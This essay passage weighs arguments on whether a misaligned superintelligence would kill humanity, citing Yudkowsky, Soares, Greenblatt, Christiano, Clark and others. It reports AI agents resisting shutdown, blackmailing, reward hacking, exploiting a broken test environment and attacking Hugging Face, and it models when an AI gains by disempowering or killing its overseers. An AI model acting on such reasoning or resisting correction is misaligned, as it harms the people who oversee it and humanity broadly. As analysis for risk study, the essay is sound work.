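This is a good objection to inevitability, though its point about single-mindedness is weaker than its point about methods. An agent with twenty goals can want power as much as an agent with one, if power would help with most of the twenty. But a model that has learned to do its work honestly won't seize power just because doing so would help. The incidents of July, six months after the essay, show that this protection is still unreliable. Agents from two leading companies abandoned the methods their developers wanted when given a hard enough task.

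Amodei himself isn't reassured, because models develop many kinds of strange behaviour and he expects some of it to be coherent, persistent and destructive. A model might imitate the rebellious AIs in science fiction, decide that humanity deserves to die because people eat animals, or conclude that it is in a video game that it wins by killing all the other players. These scenarios are speculative, but in them loss of control would lead to extinction without the model having to reason that power would help it reach some other goal, because killing people would be its aim from the start.

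He also describes an experiment that makes this strangeness easier to believe. Anthropic told Claude not to cheat, then trained it in environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, apparently concluded that it was a bad person, and began to behave destructively in other ways. The problem went away when Anthropic told it that cheating was welcome.

Amodei concludes that misalignment is a real risk, but not inevitable or probable from first principles. He doesn't estimate its probability. He runs a company that sells AI, so he benefits if people believe that careful developers can manage the danger, though he could also be killed if that belief is wrong.

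### Optimisation without wants

Others think it is a mistake to look for motives in these systems at all. In Asia Times, the journalist Jan Krikke argues that AI models that seem to deceive people are only finding high-scoring options among a vast number of possibilities, as Deep Blue did in chess and as AlphaGo did in 2016 when it surprised Go experts with a move they called beautiful. Krikke thinks safety researchers who say a model "seeks power" are describing a mathematical property of optimisation, which readers mistake for a desire.

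He wrote about older models such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5, but his argument would apply equally to the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Those agents were optimising for a score, and nothing in the investigation shows that they felt anything about it.

This is a sensible warning against reading feelings into machines, but it doesn't show that they aren't dangerous, because Hugging Face suffered the same attack whether the agents wanted a passing score or merely optimised for one. The argument for extinction depends on an AI having a persistent goal, not a self or a will.

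If misbehaviour comes from training objectives, as Krikke argues, developers can reduce it by changing how they train. The evidence partly supports this, since Anthropic reduced blackmail that way. But the solutions are less simple than he says, because developers would have to know which behaviour their training rewards, and OpenAI did not set out to reward attacks on other companies.

### From current models to a superintelligence

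Some of these failures should become rarer as AI improves. A model that resists shutdown because its instructions are ambiguous has misunderstood what people want, and a superintelligence would seldom make that mistake, whether or not it cared what they want. The more of today's misbehaviour comes from confusion, the less we can learn from it about a superintelligence. The same is true of good behaviour that depends on a developer finding exactly the right wording.

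Tests will also become harder to interpret. In 33% of the episodes in which Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to comply immediately with shutdown, it considered whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. Gemini 3.1 Pro said it suspected it was in a test in 12 of the 20 sabotage runs. A model may behave worse than it would in reality if it thinks it is playing a game, or better if it thinks it is being graded. Amodei reports that a model became more misaligned when Anthropic researchers altered its internal beliefs so that it thought nobody was evaluating it. A superintelligence would presumably be better than any current model at distinguishing tests from real situations.

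No current agent could have taken over the world in July, so it is not very surprising that investigators found none planning to. Their failure to find any wish to eliminate people is therefore only weak evidence that a superintelligence would spare them. It is still some evidence, because an agent can have a violent aim that it is unable to carry out, and such an aim might have shown up in the many pages of the agents' writing that the investigators read.

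Training could make AI's motives safer or more dangerous before anyone builds a superintelligence. Claude's blackmail rate fell from as much as 96% to zero within a few generations of models, so the motives of today's systems are not fixed. But companies also want agents that can keep working on a problem for weeks, and training for that may teach them to persist when they shouldn't. The main participant in the Hugging Face attack was an unreleased OpenAI model that the investigators call the "highly-persistent internal model". GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity. That comparison is rough, since it doesn't correct for how many agents of each model were running. But if the unreleased model did more because it was more persistent, then the persistence a superintelligence would need for a ten-year project would also make it hard to stop.

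## Would a superintelligence indifferent to people kill them anyway?

Suppose a persistent superintelligence is indifferent to people. It would make no special effort to kill anyone, but it would also never change its plans to keep anyone alive. A company that floods a valley to make a reservoir treats the beetles there in much the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that such a machine would kill everyone without disliking them. Yudkowsky writes that people contain atoms that the AI "can use for something else".

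*If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, The Argument's critical review of their book, concedes that a superintelligence able to carry out long-term plans would be "game over" for humanity unless it specifically preferred that people live well. The AI could take the matter and energy that people live on, make the planet uninhabitable through its industry, or kill people because they threaten it. These outcomes depend on different assumptions, and losing control of the AI makes some of these outcomes more likely and others less likely.

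### Taking what people live on

Soares points out that living things are fuel, so an AI could burn the biosphere for energy to think or build faster. He recalls that burning a square metre of it yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on the same area, but says he hasn't checked the figure for years.

Even if he is right, this is very little energy by the standards of the solar system. The Sun gives off as much energy in 0.4 milliseconds as Earth receives in ten days. Soares replies that an AI wouldn't have to choose between forests and asteroids. An indifferent AI would take both, as long as the forests yielded more energy than harvesting them used. If the AI had few machines, it might send them to richer sources first, but that would only postpone the harvest.

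The AI could also kill everyone without touching the biosphere. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), Earth would freeze.

This argument explains how everyone could die, which many disaster scenarios don't. People recover from plagues and wars because the survivors still have somewhere to live. On a planet without sunlight, the survivors would die too, even if nothing hunted them down.

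People often object that humans haven't wiped out cows. Soares answers that cows survive partly because people can't yet turn a cow's matter into something they would find more useful. The horse population fell sharply after the invention of the car, and many of the remaining horses survive because somebody likes them. Humans might have something to trade with a superintelligence, but Soares expects it to find better uses for their atoms.

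### Seventy-seven dollars of sunlight

Some people who want AI to advance quickly argue that the solar system is so big that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, responds by working out what leaving Earth alone would cost. Sunlight spreads out over a sphere, and Earth blocks a small disc of it. With Earth's radius *r* and its distance from the Sun *D*, its share is

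πr² / 4πD² = (6.4 × 10⁶ m)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹ m)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

An AI that left a hole in its Dyson sphere for Earth would therefore lose a little under half a billionth of the sunlight it could collect. Yudkowsky compares this with asking Bernard Arnault, the luxury-goods billionaire, for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but that doesn't give him a reason to pay. Even if he gave money away at random, any particular request would be unlikely to succeed, because he would run out after about 2 billion gifts of $77 and there are far more than 2 billion things he could spend it on.

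Commenters on the post objected that Arnault has given around $100 million to charity, so anyone who expected him to spare a little for people in need would have been right. One commenter added that humanity would only be asking to keep something it already has. These are fair points about Arnault, but they depend on his caring somewhat about other people. Yudkowsky argues only that an agent won't give up even a tiny part of its wealth for a goal it has no interest in.

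Keeping people alive without preserving the planet could take even less energy. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts. That is about 1/200,000 of the sunlight reaching Earth, or a thirtieth of a cent in the comparison with Arnault's fortune. Growing food and keeping people warm would take much more.

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt also concludes that an AI would give up very little by keeping people alive, but he thinks most of the loss would come from delay. Earth's share of sunlight is tiny compared with the light of billions of stars that an AI could go on to collect. Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would slow the AI's expansion by probably less than a month, and very likely less than a year, so it would lose well under a billionth of the resources that AIs could eventually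 reach. Preserving Earth's environment would use more than keeping people in shelters, but probably still less than a billionth. Scanning people's brains and running them as software might use only a trillionth. A billionth of Arnault's $170 billion is $170, and a trillionth is 17 cents.

Both sides agree that sparing humanity would take very little of a superintelligence's resources. Greenblatt also agrees that an AI with effectively all power and no motive to keep people alive would end up killing them. The two sides disagree about whether it would have such a motive. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Resources for Chapter 5*, an online supplement to their book, that AI is unlikely to care about people even a little. Soares thinks that making it care a tiny bit would be almost as hard as aligning it completely. Greenblatt thinks at least a slight motive is likely, whether from the AI's own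 preferences or from dealings with others who care about humans.

Let *w* be the value the AI places on humanity's survival, as a fraction of the value of everything it could do with its resources. If sparing people costs a billionth of that value, it spares them when

w > 10⁻⁹

A completely indifferent AI has *w* = 0, so it would kill people no matter how few resources it would give up by sparing them. An AI with *w* = 10⁻⁶ would care about people very little, but still a thousand times more than it would need to in order to spare them. So showing that a superintelligence wouldn't care *much* about people doesn't show that it would kill them for their resources.

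### When slight concern is too little

Greenblatt lists several exceptions, including impatience. An AI that valued each year 5% less than the year before would lose about 0.4% of everything it valued by waiting a month. That is roughly 4 million times a billionth, and far more than an AI with *w* = 10⁻⁶ would give up. However, Greenblatt points out that an impatient AI would have less reason to take over and more reason to accept a deal with people.

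Competition could also increase what an AI would give up by protecting people. If several AIs were racing to expand and couldn't agree on limits, one that slowed down to protect people might lose a large share of its resources to the others. An AI might also care slightly about people but never get around to acting on it. Human organisations rarely deal with minor priorities unrelated to their main work, even those that would take little effort. Greenblatt considers such neglect plausible but unlikely for an AI in the middle of a massive industrial expansion.

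An AI that cared slightly about people might also care about the wrong thing. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post imagined an AI that valued some particular computation in the human brain and filled the world with chips that imitated it. Even if the AI wanted real people to survive, it might move them into a shelter and boil the oceans, because maintaining the shelter would take fewer resources than keeping the planet habitable.

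### Would it want all the sunlight?

Yudkowsky acknowledges that his argument assumes at least one superintelligence would try to take all the sunlight, although each might be content with a few gigawatts. He defends this assumption on commercial grounds. If an AI escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would consider it a failure and build another.

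He also expects training on hard problems to produce persistence. In 2024 OpenAI gave its model o1-preview a hacking challenge, but the computer it was meant to break into had failed to start. The model found a misconfigured control interface, started a new copy of the computer and had it print the answer. The agents that attacked Hugging Face two years later were much more persistent. But these systems persisted at limited tasks, which is different from wanting unlimited energy.

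Yudkowsky gives two more technical reasons. An AI that only wants a good enough result might get it by building a successor that always wants more. And an AI that gets a hundred different goals from training probably wants ever more energy if just one of them is open-ended.

The point about successors is the weaker of the two. It shows only that an easygoing AI could build a tireless one. The easygoing AI might have good reason not to, since the successor could take its few gigawatts of power too.

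The point about a hundred goals is stronger, because once the AI had satisfied its modest goals, it would use any further resources for the open-ended one. But by the same reasoning, one of the hundred goals might be a concern for people, and it would need very little weight to save them. Soares would reply that the AI would spare people only if it preferred having them around to whatever it could build from their atoms. If he is right, most goals involving people wouldn't protect them.

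### Too hot for people

An AI might also make Earth uninhabitable long before it enclosed the Sun. I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review* summarises such a scenario from Yudkowsky and Soares's book. In the scenario's last stage, a superintelligence called Sable develops molecular machines and fusion reactors. The fusion plants multiply and, as a side effect, make Earth too hot for humans to survive, though not too hot for factories. The oceans boil off as coolant, and eventually Sable turns all of Earth's matter into factories, solar panels and computers.

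Waste heat from industry could plausibly make Earth too hot for people to survive. Nearly all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat, which a planet gets rid of by radiating it into space. People currently use about 20 terawatts, while Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If industry grew 6,000-fold and released as much heat as Earth absorbs from the Sun, Earth would have to radiate twice as much heat as it does now. Radiated heat increases with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so Earth's absolute temperature would have to rise by a factor of 2^(1/4), or about 1.19. The average surface temperature would go from 15 °C to roughly 70 °C, even without any change in the atmosphere.

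A 6,000-fold increase takes between 12 and 13 doublings. If energy use grew by 2% a year, doubling every 35 years, this would take more than four centuries. If machines that build other machines doubled it every year, it would take about 13 years. So this argument depends on an AI expanding industry enormously on Earth, though not on it wanting the whole Sun. An AI might prefer to build in space, where sunlight is more plentiful, but it would probably start where the mines and factories already are.

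Greenblatt notes that some AIs might not want to expand rapidly, perhaps because they dislike change. But if several AIs had power, a single one that wanted to expand could be enough to cause rapid expansion, unless the others agreed to prevent it or fought it. He also thinks AIs that expanded slowly might still kill people as a side effect of something else.

I'd Rather Be Writing finds Yudkowsky and Soares's vague account of how people would die unconvincing. They reply that people can't picture a superintelligence's technology, just as an Aztec warrior couldn't have understood a Spanish gun before seeing one. This is a reasonable reply about weapons, but it matters less for waste heat, which would be deadly whatever technology produced it.

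### Killing people because they are dangerous

Soares thinks an AI that could use more resources would kill people anyway, and would also have a reason to do so deliberately. People who had just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be able to challenge the first even if people themselves could not. He expects the AI would find it easier to kill people than to make everything it builds strong enough to withstand whatever they created next.

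A superintelligence would have little reason to kill people in self-defence if they couldn't switch it off, damage it or interfere with its plans. So the more certain someone is that humans couldn't control a superintelligence, the less they can rely on self-defence to argue that it would kill everyone.

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) models how the motive changes with people's power to override an AI. The expected loss to the AI's goal from human intervention is d = vL, where *v* is the probability that people intervene and *L* is the loss if they do. The AI faces this expected loss whether it wants to make paperclips or plant trees, provided that its goal takes time, doesn't itself require people to exist and flourish, and wouldn't benefit from their corrections.

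The AI could simply accept the cost. It could also make itself indispensable, influence people so that they are less likely to intervene, or remove them. In Clark's model, removing people is better than accepting the cost if

q(d − S) − c − p(d′ − d) > 0

Here *q* is the chance that an attempt to remove people succeeds, and *S* is what the AI loses when people no longer supply it with electricity, hardware and repairs. The AI gives up *c* to make the attempt, *p* is the chance that the attempt provokes people into intervening, and *d′* is what the AI loses if they do.

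Suppose, with invented numbers, that achieving the goal completely is worth 100 to the AI. An ordinary intervention would lower that value by 80, a provoked one by 90, and an attempt to remove people by 1.

| Situation | *v* | *S* | *q* | *p* | Net value of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI still needs people, and they can fight back | 5% | 30 | 90% | 10% | −33 |
| The AI no longer needs people, but they can fight back | 5% | 0 | 90% | 10% | −6 |
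| People could still intervene, but could hardly survive a surprise attack | 5% | 0 | 99.9% | 0.1% | +2.9 |
| People have almost no power | 0.01% | 0 | 100% | 0% | −1 |

A superintelligence indifferent to people benefits from killing them only when they are still dangerous, it no longer needs them, and it can attack with little risk. While it depends on them, killing them would be self-destructive. Once they are almost powerless, they pose too little threat to justify the effort.

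However, the last result depends on how much the AI would lose by killing people. In this example, people with almost no power still impose an expected loss of 0.008 on the AI. An indifferent AI would kill everyone if it would lose less than that by doing so. Complete loss of control therefore weakens the motive to kill people but doesn't eliminate it. A motive this weak is easily outweighed, though, perhaps even by a slight concern for people.

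Clark writes that his result shows an AI has an incentive but leaves open how strong it is, and he doesn't claim to predict extinction. The result doesn't apply to an AI that is unsure of its own goals or expects its overseers to catch its mistakes, because such an AI benefits from oversight. Clark also points out that the people able to override an AI, such as its operators and regulators, are a small part of humanity. An AI could lock them out and keep nearly everything the rest of humanity supplies. Even an AI that wanted people to flourish might prevent them from ever overruling it. Clark's argument therefore supports disempowerment much better than killing 8 billion people.

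The threat of a rival is harder to dismiss, because people who couldn't hurt a superintelligence themselves might build another that could. But they would need advanced chips and a great deal of electricity. A superintelligence with near-absolute power could take away the chip factories and leave the people alive, and a farming village without electricity wouldn't be able to build a rival. Soares could reply that killing everyone would be simpler than watching them forever. A completely indifferent AI would choose whichever took less effort. The threat is most serious while people still have the factories, and it matters less if the AI already faces other superintelligences.

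Greenblatt likewise expects weaker AIs to have more reason to kill large numbers of people, because they would find it harder to take over otherwise. Failed takeovers could also kill many people. If there were many rogue AIs, one of them would be more likely to gain from causing something like a pandemic. But an AI might spare people during a takeover to keep human allies. An AI struggling for control may have a strong reason to kill but still need people, and it may be unable to reach all of them, so mass death is much easier to explain at this stage than extinction.

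Slight concern would also protect people less during a struggle. An AI with *w* = 10⁻⁶ would kill them if that raised its chance of success by one percentage point, even though it would slow its expansion by a month to save them.

### Could a caring superintelligence kill everyone by accident?

The researcher Forrest Landry and his student Remmelt Ellen think people would die even if a superintelligence cared about them a great deal. Their theory is called "substrate-needs convergence" (a substrate is the physical material something is made of). Ellen sets it out in *The Control Problem*, and Will Petillo summarises it in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*. The argument is roughly as follows.

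1. A self-sufficient AI consists of a huge number of software and hardware parts, which it has to keep repairing, replacing and updating.
2. It can't foresee every effect of these changes.
3. Some changes will happen to make a part better at getting itself maintained and copied. Such parts will spread by natural selection, whatever the AI wants.
4. No system of control could keep catching enough of them.
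5. Machines and people need different conditions. Making chips, for example, involves temperatures and chemicals that would kill a person.
6. The machinery will therefore gradually change the planet to suit itself, until organic life dies out.

Ellen reports Landry's estimate that this would take less than 500 years. Life on Earth took billions of years to produce a species that could cause a mass extinction, but machines could copy software almost instantly and reproduce hardware in days or months. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, an introduction to a series of posts about the theory, limits it to fully self-sufficient machine ecosystems. It therefore doesn't apply while people still run the mines and factories.

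If Landry and Ellen are right, the case for extinction doesn't depend on the AI's goals. Their weakest premise is that no control could be sufficient, which Petillo doesn't prove. When a reader of *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* asked where to find the proof, a defender of the theory answered that people first had to understand the overall shape of the argument.

Another reader objected that small errors don't have to build up, because engineers already run very complicated systems with low failure rates and can add backups. A defender of the theory replied with the example of a Boeing aircraft that lost a door mid-flight, even though the company had tightened its controls after two earlier disasters. That example shows that control sometimes fails, but since most aircraft continue to fly safely, it doesn't show that failures must build up until control breaks down completely.

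Remmelt makes a better argument for his premise in *The Convergent Dynamic We Missed*. Any inspection that removes the harmful parts it can detect will leave the ones it can't, and those will spread. Bacteria develop resistance to antibiotics in a similar way. He also doubts that the methods that correct errors in single bits of data would work for a whole industrial system, where it is much less clear what counts as an error. But a superintelligence could improve its inspections as well. To show that these must eventually fail, Landry and Ellen would need to show that harmful parts would appear and spread faster than the superintelligence could learn to find them. They have shown that perfect control is impossible, which is a much weaker claim.

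A commenter on Remmelt Ellen's post suggested that a superintelligence that cared about people could put most of its machinery on uninhabited planets, or shut itself down if even that were too dangerous. Ellen answers that this assumes an AI could stay aligned in the first place, which he denies. But he describes a gradual process. If it takes anything like 500 years, a superintelligence that started out caring about people would have plenty of time to read his argument and move its factories or switch itself off before its goals had drifted very far.

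## What could give a superintelligence a reason to keep people alive?

A superintelligence could probably keep people alive by giving up less than a billionth of the resources it could reach, so even a very weak reason might be enough. Humans might be able to give it a reason by offering it something in return. It might also keep people alive without any such bargain, because it is slightly kind, because it concludes through moral reasoning that it should, or because it expects some other power to reward it.

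### A little kindness

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks it quite plausible that an AI would be slightly kind to humans. In a comment on Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*, he works out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. He thinks most societies would spend far more than that on preserving the environment, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Because minds seem to pick up preferences messily, he sees many ways for an AI to end up caring slightly about the civilisation that created it.

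In a related exchange with Soares, Christiano argues that training makes AI more likely to be kind to people. Language models learn to imitate people, who are often kind, and developers expect the models to be kind too. Human evolution involved no such deliberate training, yet people protect animals that can do nothing for them in return. He thinks humans would spend more than a millionth of their resources on what weaker creatures want. Humans are only one example, but they are the only minds of this sort anyone has observed, so he thinks it is unreasonable to be confident that AI will be a million times less kind.

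Christiano assumes only that an AI could learn kindness from people, not that kindness comes with intelligence. But an AI can also learn cruelty from human writing, and it can imitate kind behaviour without having a lasting motive to be kind. Christiano accepts that an AI would stop being kind if developers trained it for long enough on tasks where kindness was a serious handicap. Training an AI to win wars might have that effect.

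Training could also leave an AI with unwelcome preferences about people. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt points out that people feature so heavily in training that an AI might come to want something specific done to them, possibly something as bad as death. He considers this unlikely, because an AI that thought its preferences through would probably end up caring about something less specific than what happens to the people alive today. But the same reflection could also weaken a preference for keeping those people alive.

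### Would it survive reflection?

Soares has a similar worry. He thinks an AI is moderately likely to care a tiny bit about something resembling humans, but he expects it to build an improved replica of them, which he counts as killing everyone. His claim that a little care is almost as hard to instil as full alignment refers to care that still protects real people once the AI is extremely capable and has reflected on what it wants.

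Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book, that an AI that wanted to preserve humanity would probably also want to change it in some ways. People who want to preserve nature have other values too, so they might still, if they could, get rid of the mosquitoes that kill children, or anaesthetise the animals that insect larvae eat alive.

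The AI would also have to interpret its preference. Suppose it wants "free people getting what they want" and sets aside a billionth of the universe for that purpose. It might grant every wish, including one person's wish for humanity to end. It might enforce the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or decide that all animals count as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. It might move everyone's mind into a computer, where the first person to master the system becomes a permanent dictator.

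Yudkowsky and Soares offer these examples as illustrations, not predictions. The examples show that slight care for people could easily lead to a terrible future. But in most of them some people are still alive, at least as digital minds, so they are weaker evidence that slight care would fail to prevent extinction.

Christiano makes a similar point about survival. If humans tried to help a weaker species and its members hated the plan, most people would try something else. They could see that the creatures didn't want to die without having a theory of what the creatures would ideally want. This is a good reply if the AI cares about what actual people want, but not if it cares about something that only resembles them, like the replica.

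After this exchange, Soares said he was somewhat more inclined to expect that a misaligned AI would warp existing people rather than kill them. Whether that counts as survival depends partly on definition, so two people could expect the same events and disagree about whether humanity had died out. Greenblatt, for example, counts it as death if an AI turns someone into an extremely different person without their informed consent.

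An AI might want power more than it wanted to respect human decisions, yet still prefer not to kill anyone. People often have enough conscience to avoid one crime and not another. Many burglars, for example, would never murder a householder. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes doubts that an AI that had taken over would care about people at all, arguing that to make it care in the right way, developers would have to get so much right that it probably wouldn't have taken over in the first place. A takeover would be evidence that training had gone badly, but a badly trained AI might still care about people enough not to kill them.

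*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that strange motives are dangerous mainly in systems that push extremely hard for long-term outcomes. Developers could aim for AI that follows instructions safely, where small errors in its values would matter less. This argument is more reassuring about the AI systems that come before superintelligence than about a superintelligence that has already escaped control. But even an escaped superintelligence would have less reason to replace people with something it liked slightly better if it didn't try to satisfy every preference as fully as possible.

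### When a millionth is enough

Suppose, with invented numbers, that using everything within reach for its own project is worth a trillion points to an AI, and keeping people alive is worth a million, a millionth as much. Sparing them delays its expansion by a month, which loses it a billionth of the trillion, or 1,000 points. The AI still comes out 999,000 points ahead, so it spares them.

The same slight concern can fail in other circumstances:

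| Situation | Points gained by sparing people | Points lost | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is patient and has no rivals | 1 million | 1,000 | Spares them |
| It values each year 1% less than the year before | 1 million | About 840 million | Kills them |
| It is in a race, and a month's delay gives a rival 1% of everything | 1 million | 10 billion | Kills them |
| It is equally satisfied with a replica that it can make for almost nothing | 0 | 1,000 | Kills them |

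The AI could be patient by human standards and still kill everyone. If it valued each year 0.0012% less than the year before, the loss from a month's delay would outweigh the million points. It might find a way to spare people with less delay, but the argument that slight concern for people would keep them alive still requires the AI to be extraordinarily patient.

Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AI systems is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. If the rivals in the example agreed to wait a month, each would lose only a billionth of its share, and people would be safe again. So people's survival might depend on how much AI systems could trust each other.

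With the replica, the AI doesn't need to be impatient or afraid of rivals. It gets its million points whether or not real people survive.

All four cases assume that the AI's concern for people is a fixed share of everything it values. Placing a fixed value on each person could protect them much less. The commenter on Greenblatt's notes also imagines an AI that loses 1 point for each person it kills and gains 1,000 for each star it uses. Killing 8 billion people would be as bad for this AI as losing 8 million stars. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) cites a calculation by Toby Ord that each year of delay puts three galaxies permanently out of reach. At about 100 billion stars per galaxy, the AI would accept a delay of roughly 14 minutes to avoid killing everyone.

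### Would a wiser AI be kinder?

A superintelligence would presumably understand ethics better than humans do, and some people expect that understanding to give it better values. They hope this would be more dependable than kindness left over from training.

The orthogonality thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so it doesn't rule out a superintelligence coming to value people as it learns more. But knowing how the world works doesn't seem to determine what an agent wants, since a doctor and a poisoner can know the same things about arsenic and have different goals.

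Some philosophers reply that there are moral truths, and that nobody can fully grasp that an act is wrong without having some motive to avoid it. On this view, a superintelligence that discovered these truths would have some motive to act on them, whatever it had wanted before. Philosophers have argued over both claims for centuries without settling either.

Moral argument sometimes changes what people do. In the eighteenth century the Quaker preacher John Woolman travelled around the American colonies persuading slaveholders to free their slaves. The people he persuaded already cared about justice and about what God wanted, and he showed them that slavery was incompatible with both. An AI that cared only about extending a calculation might follow every step of such an argument and find nothing in it that mattered to the calculation.

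In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2022), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that the usual argument for extinction uses "intelligence" in two senses. The premise that AI will become superintelligent and escape human control refers to general intelligence, the kind humans have, which includes the ability to ask whether one's ends are worth pursuing. The premise that any level of intelligence can go with any goal refers to instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given end. They conclude that, because the premises use different senses of the word, extinction doesn't follow from them.

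A defender of the argument can answer by using "intelligence" in the instrumental sense throughout. A chess engine beats every human without evaluating whether chess is worth playing. If science, strategy and persuasion are also largely a matter of finding means to ends, an AI could surpass humans at all of them, and take power, without questioning its final goal.

Müller and Cannon would have to show that these abilities require an agent to reflect on its final goals. This is somewhat plausible, since a researcher constantly has to decide which questions are worth asking. But she can abandon one line of work after another without doubting that she wants to cure malaria.

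An AI that did question its goals might decide to keep them. It would need some standard for judging whether paperclips were worth making, and if its only standard was how many paperclips would result, it would conclude that they were. Müller and Cannon have shown that the argument needs a definition of intelligence, but they haven't shown that a generally intelligent machine would be kind. They accept that AI with only instrumental intelligence could do very serious damage if people designed or used it badly.

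Even a moral superintelligence might not spare humanity. Some philosophers hold that the best action is the one that produces the most happiness, whoever feels it. An AI that agreed might replace 8 billion people with a much larger number of happier minds, while one that thought people had a right to go on living would refuse. Anyone who expects a superintelligence to spare people because it is wise is therefore also predicting which moral theory it would accept.

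### Goals that can change

Most writers who predict extinction assume that a superintelligence would keep whatever final goal it started with. In Yudkowsky's example, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die and knows he would kill them after taking it. An AI built to make paperclips would nearly always reject a new goal for the same reason. If this is right, a superintelligence would remain as kind or as indifferent to people as it was at the start.

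The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig disputes this in *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020). He argues that the case against machines that can revise their own final goals rests on doubtful assumptions about what goals are. He thinks an AI with general intelligence may well change its final goal as it understands the world better.

An AI trained to win human approval might learn that "approval" could mean a tick on a form, a pleasant feeling or a considered judgement, and find that its original goal doesn't settle which to pursue. It would be in a similar position to a missionary who aims to save souls and comes to believe that there are none. His old goal doesn't tell him what to do instead, so he might devote himself to relieving suffering, or to nothing in particular.

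Gandhi could refuse the pill because he knew what it would do to him, but the missionary could not know what he would come to believe until he had learned it. The pill example therefore gives good reason to expect that a superintelligence would resist changes others tried to impose on it, but much less reason to expect that its goals would stay the same as it made discoveries of its own.

Southan, Ward and Semler deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so the agent isn't failing to do what the goal requires. Their argument is less convincing when the agent foresees the change. If Gandhi took the pill, he would be doing something he knew would defeat a goal he still had when he swallowed it.

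Some goals are probably more stable than others. If an AI's goal is to make paperclips, new discoveries in physics are unlikely to make it unsure what counts as one. Concepts such as "person", "freedom" and "wellbeing" are much harder to define, especially for an AI that could copy or merge minds. Goals that would protect people may therefore be more likely to change than goals that would threaten them.

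If Totschnig is right, nobody can confidently predict a superintelligence's long-term behavior from its initial goals. This casts equal doubt on the predictions that a paperclip maker would pursue paperclips until everyone is dead and that a kind AI would look after people forever.

However, the uncertainty is worse for humanity than it might seem, because extinction is permanent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a kind AI reconsiders its goals once a century, with a 1% chance each time that it stops caring whether people live. The chance that it never stops caring in 10,000 years is about 37%. An AI that starts out indifferent has the same 1% chance each century of becoming kind, but that won't help anyone if it has already wiped out humanity.

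The chance of a bad change needn't stay at 1%. It would fall over time if reflection tends to improve values, and an AI might do most of its rethinking early, before it had built enough industry to harm anyone. But then the hope again depends on moral reasoning, not just on the AI being free to change its mind.

### Buyers among the stars

A superintelligence that cared nothing for people might still keep them alive if someone else would buy them. As it expanded through space, it might meet other civilisations, some of which might care whether its creators had survived, and it could sell the surviving people to them.

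A superintelligence that hoped to sell people to aliens wouldn't need to keep their bodies alive. In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Soares suggests that an AI might scan human brains before killing people and keep the scans in case it found a buyer. Friendly aliens might then revive people and give them a small place to live. He considers this possible but calls it "banking on the competence and compassion of aliens".

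The aliens would also have to care about humans in particular. The commenter on Greenblatt's notes points out that aliens who just wanted more happy beings to exist could create a trillion of their own.

### A test the AI can't see through

The most elaborate proposal involves a buyer that the AI never meets. Matolcsi traces the idea back to a message posted by Rolf Nelson in 2007. His own version works like this:

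1. Suppose that humanity, or a civilisation much like it, manages to align a superintelligence and settles a large part of the universe.
2. It then runs a great many simulations of societies that are about to build advanced AI. They are so convincing that an AI that has just taken over can't tell whether its world is real.
3. If a simulated AI leaves people free on Earth and changes its own code so that it will never harm them, the simulators give it 10 real planets.
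4. If it harms people, or starts investigating whether it is in a simulation before making this change, the best it can hope for is a computer to run on.

An AI that took over the real Earth would have to consider that it might be in one of these simulations. By sparing people, it loses one planet if its world is real and gains ten if it isn't. Let *p* be the probability that it is in such a simulation. An AI that simply wants as many planets as possible should spare people if

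10*p* > 1 − *p*

which is true when *p* is more than 1/11, or about 9%. If the AI also minds the delay, the simulators have to offer more. Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would lose it at most a hundred-millionth of everything it could reach, and he thinks enough people would agree to pay ten times that.

The simulators and the real AI never communicate. Each acts on a prediction of what the other would do, an arrangement known as acausal trade.

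Soares objects that simulators might reward an AI for anything, from being nice to humans to filling the universe with corkscrews. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 20% chance that its simulators would give it 10 planets for sparing people, a 15% chance that they would give it 10 planets for using Earth for something else, and a 65% chance that its world is real, in which case sparing people would only lose it one planet, Earth. Sparing people then gains it 2 planets on average, while killing them gains it slightly more, 1.5 from the second kind of simulator plus 0.65 in the real world.

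Matolcsi thinks humanity's successful descendants are the most obvious candidates, because they would be especially interested in the moment when people first built advanced AI. He published his proposal partly so that a future AI could read it and see that some people intended to carry it out.

Soares also expects an AI to notice when it is in the real world, because reality contains far more computing power than any simulation could. This objection is strong against simulations that people might run today, but weaker against those run by a civilisation with the resources of whole galaxies, which could also tamper with the AI's sensors and even its thinking. In Matolcsi's scenario, the AI also has to commit itself before it is clever enough to be sure whether it is in a simulation.

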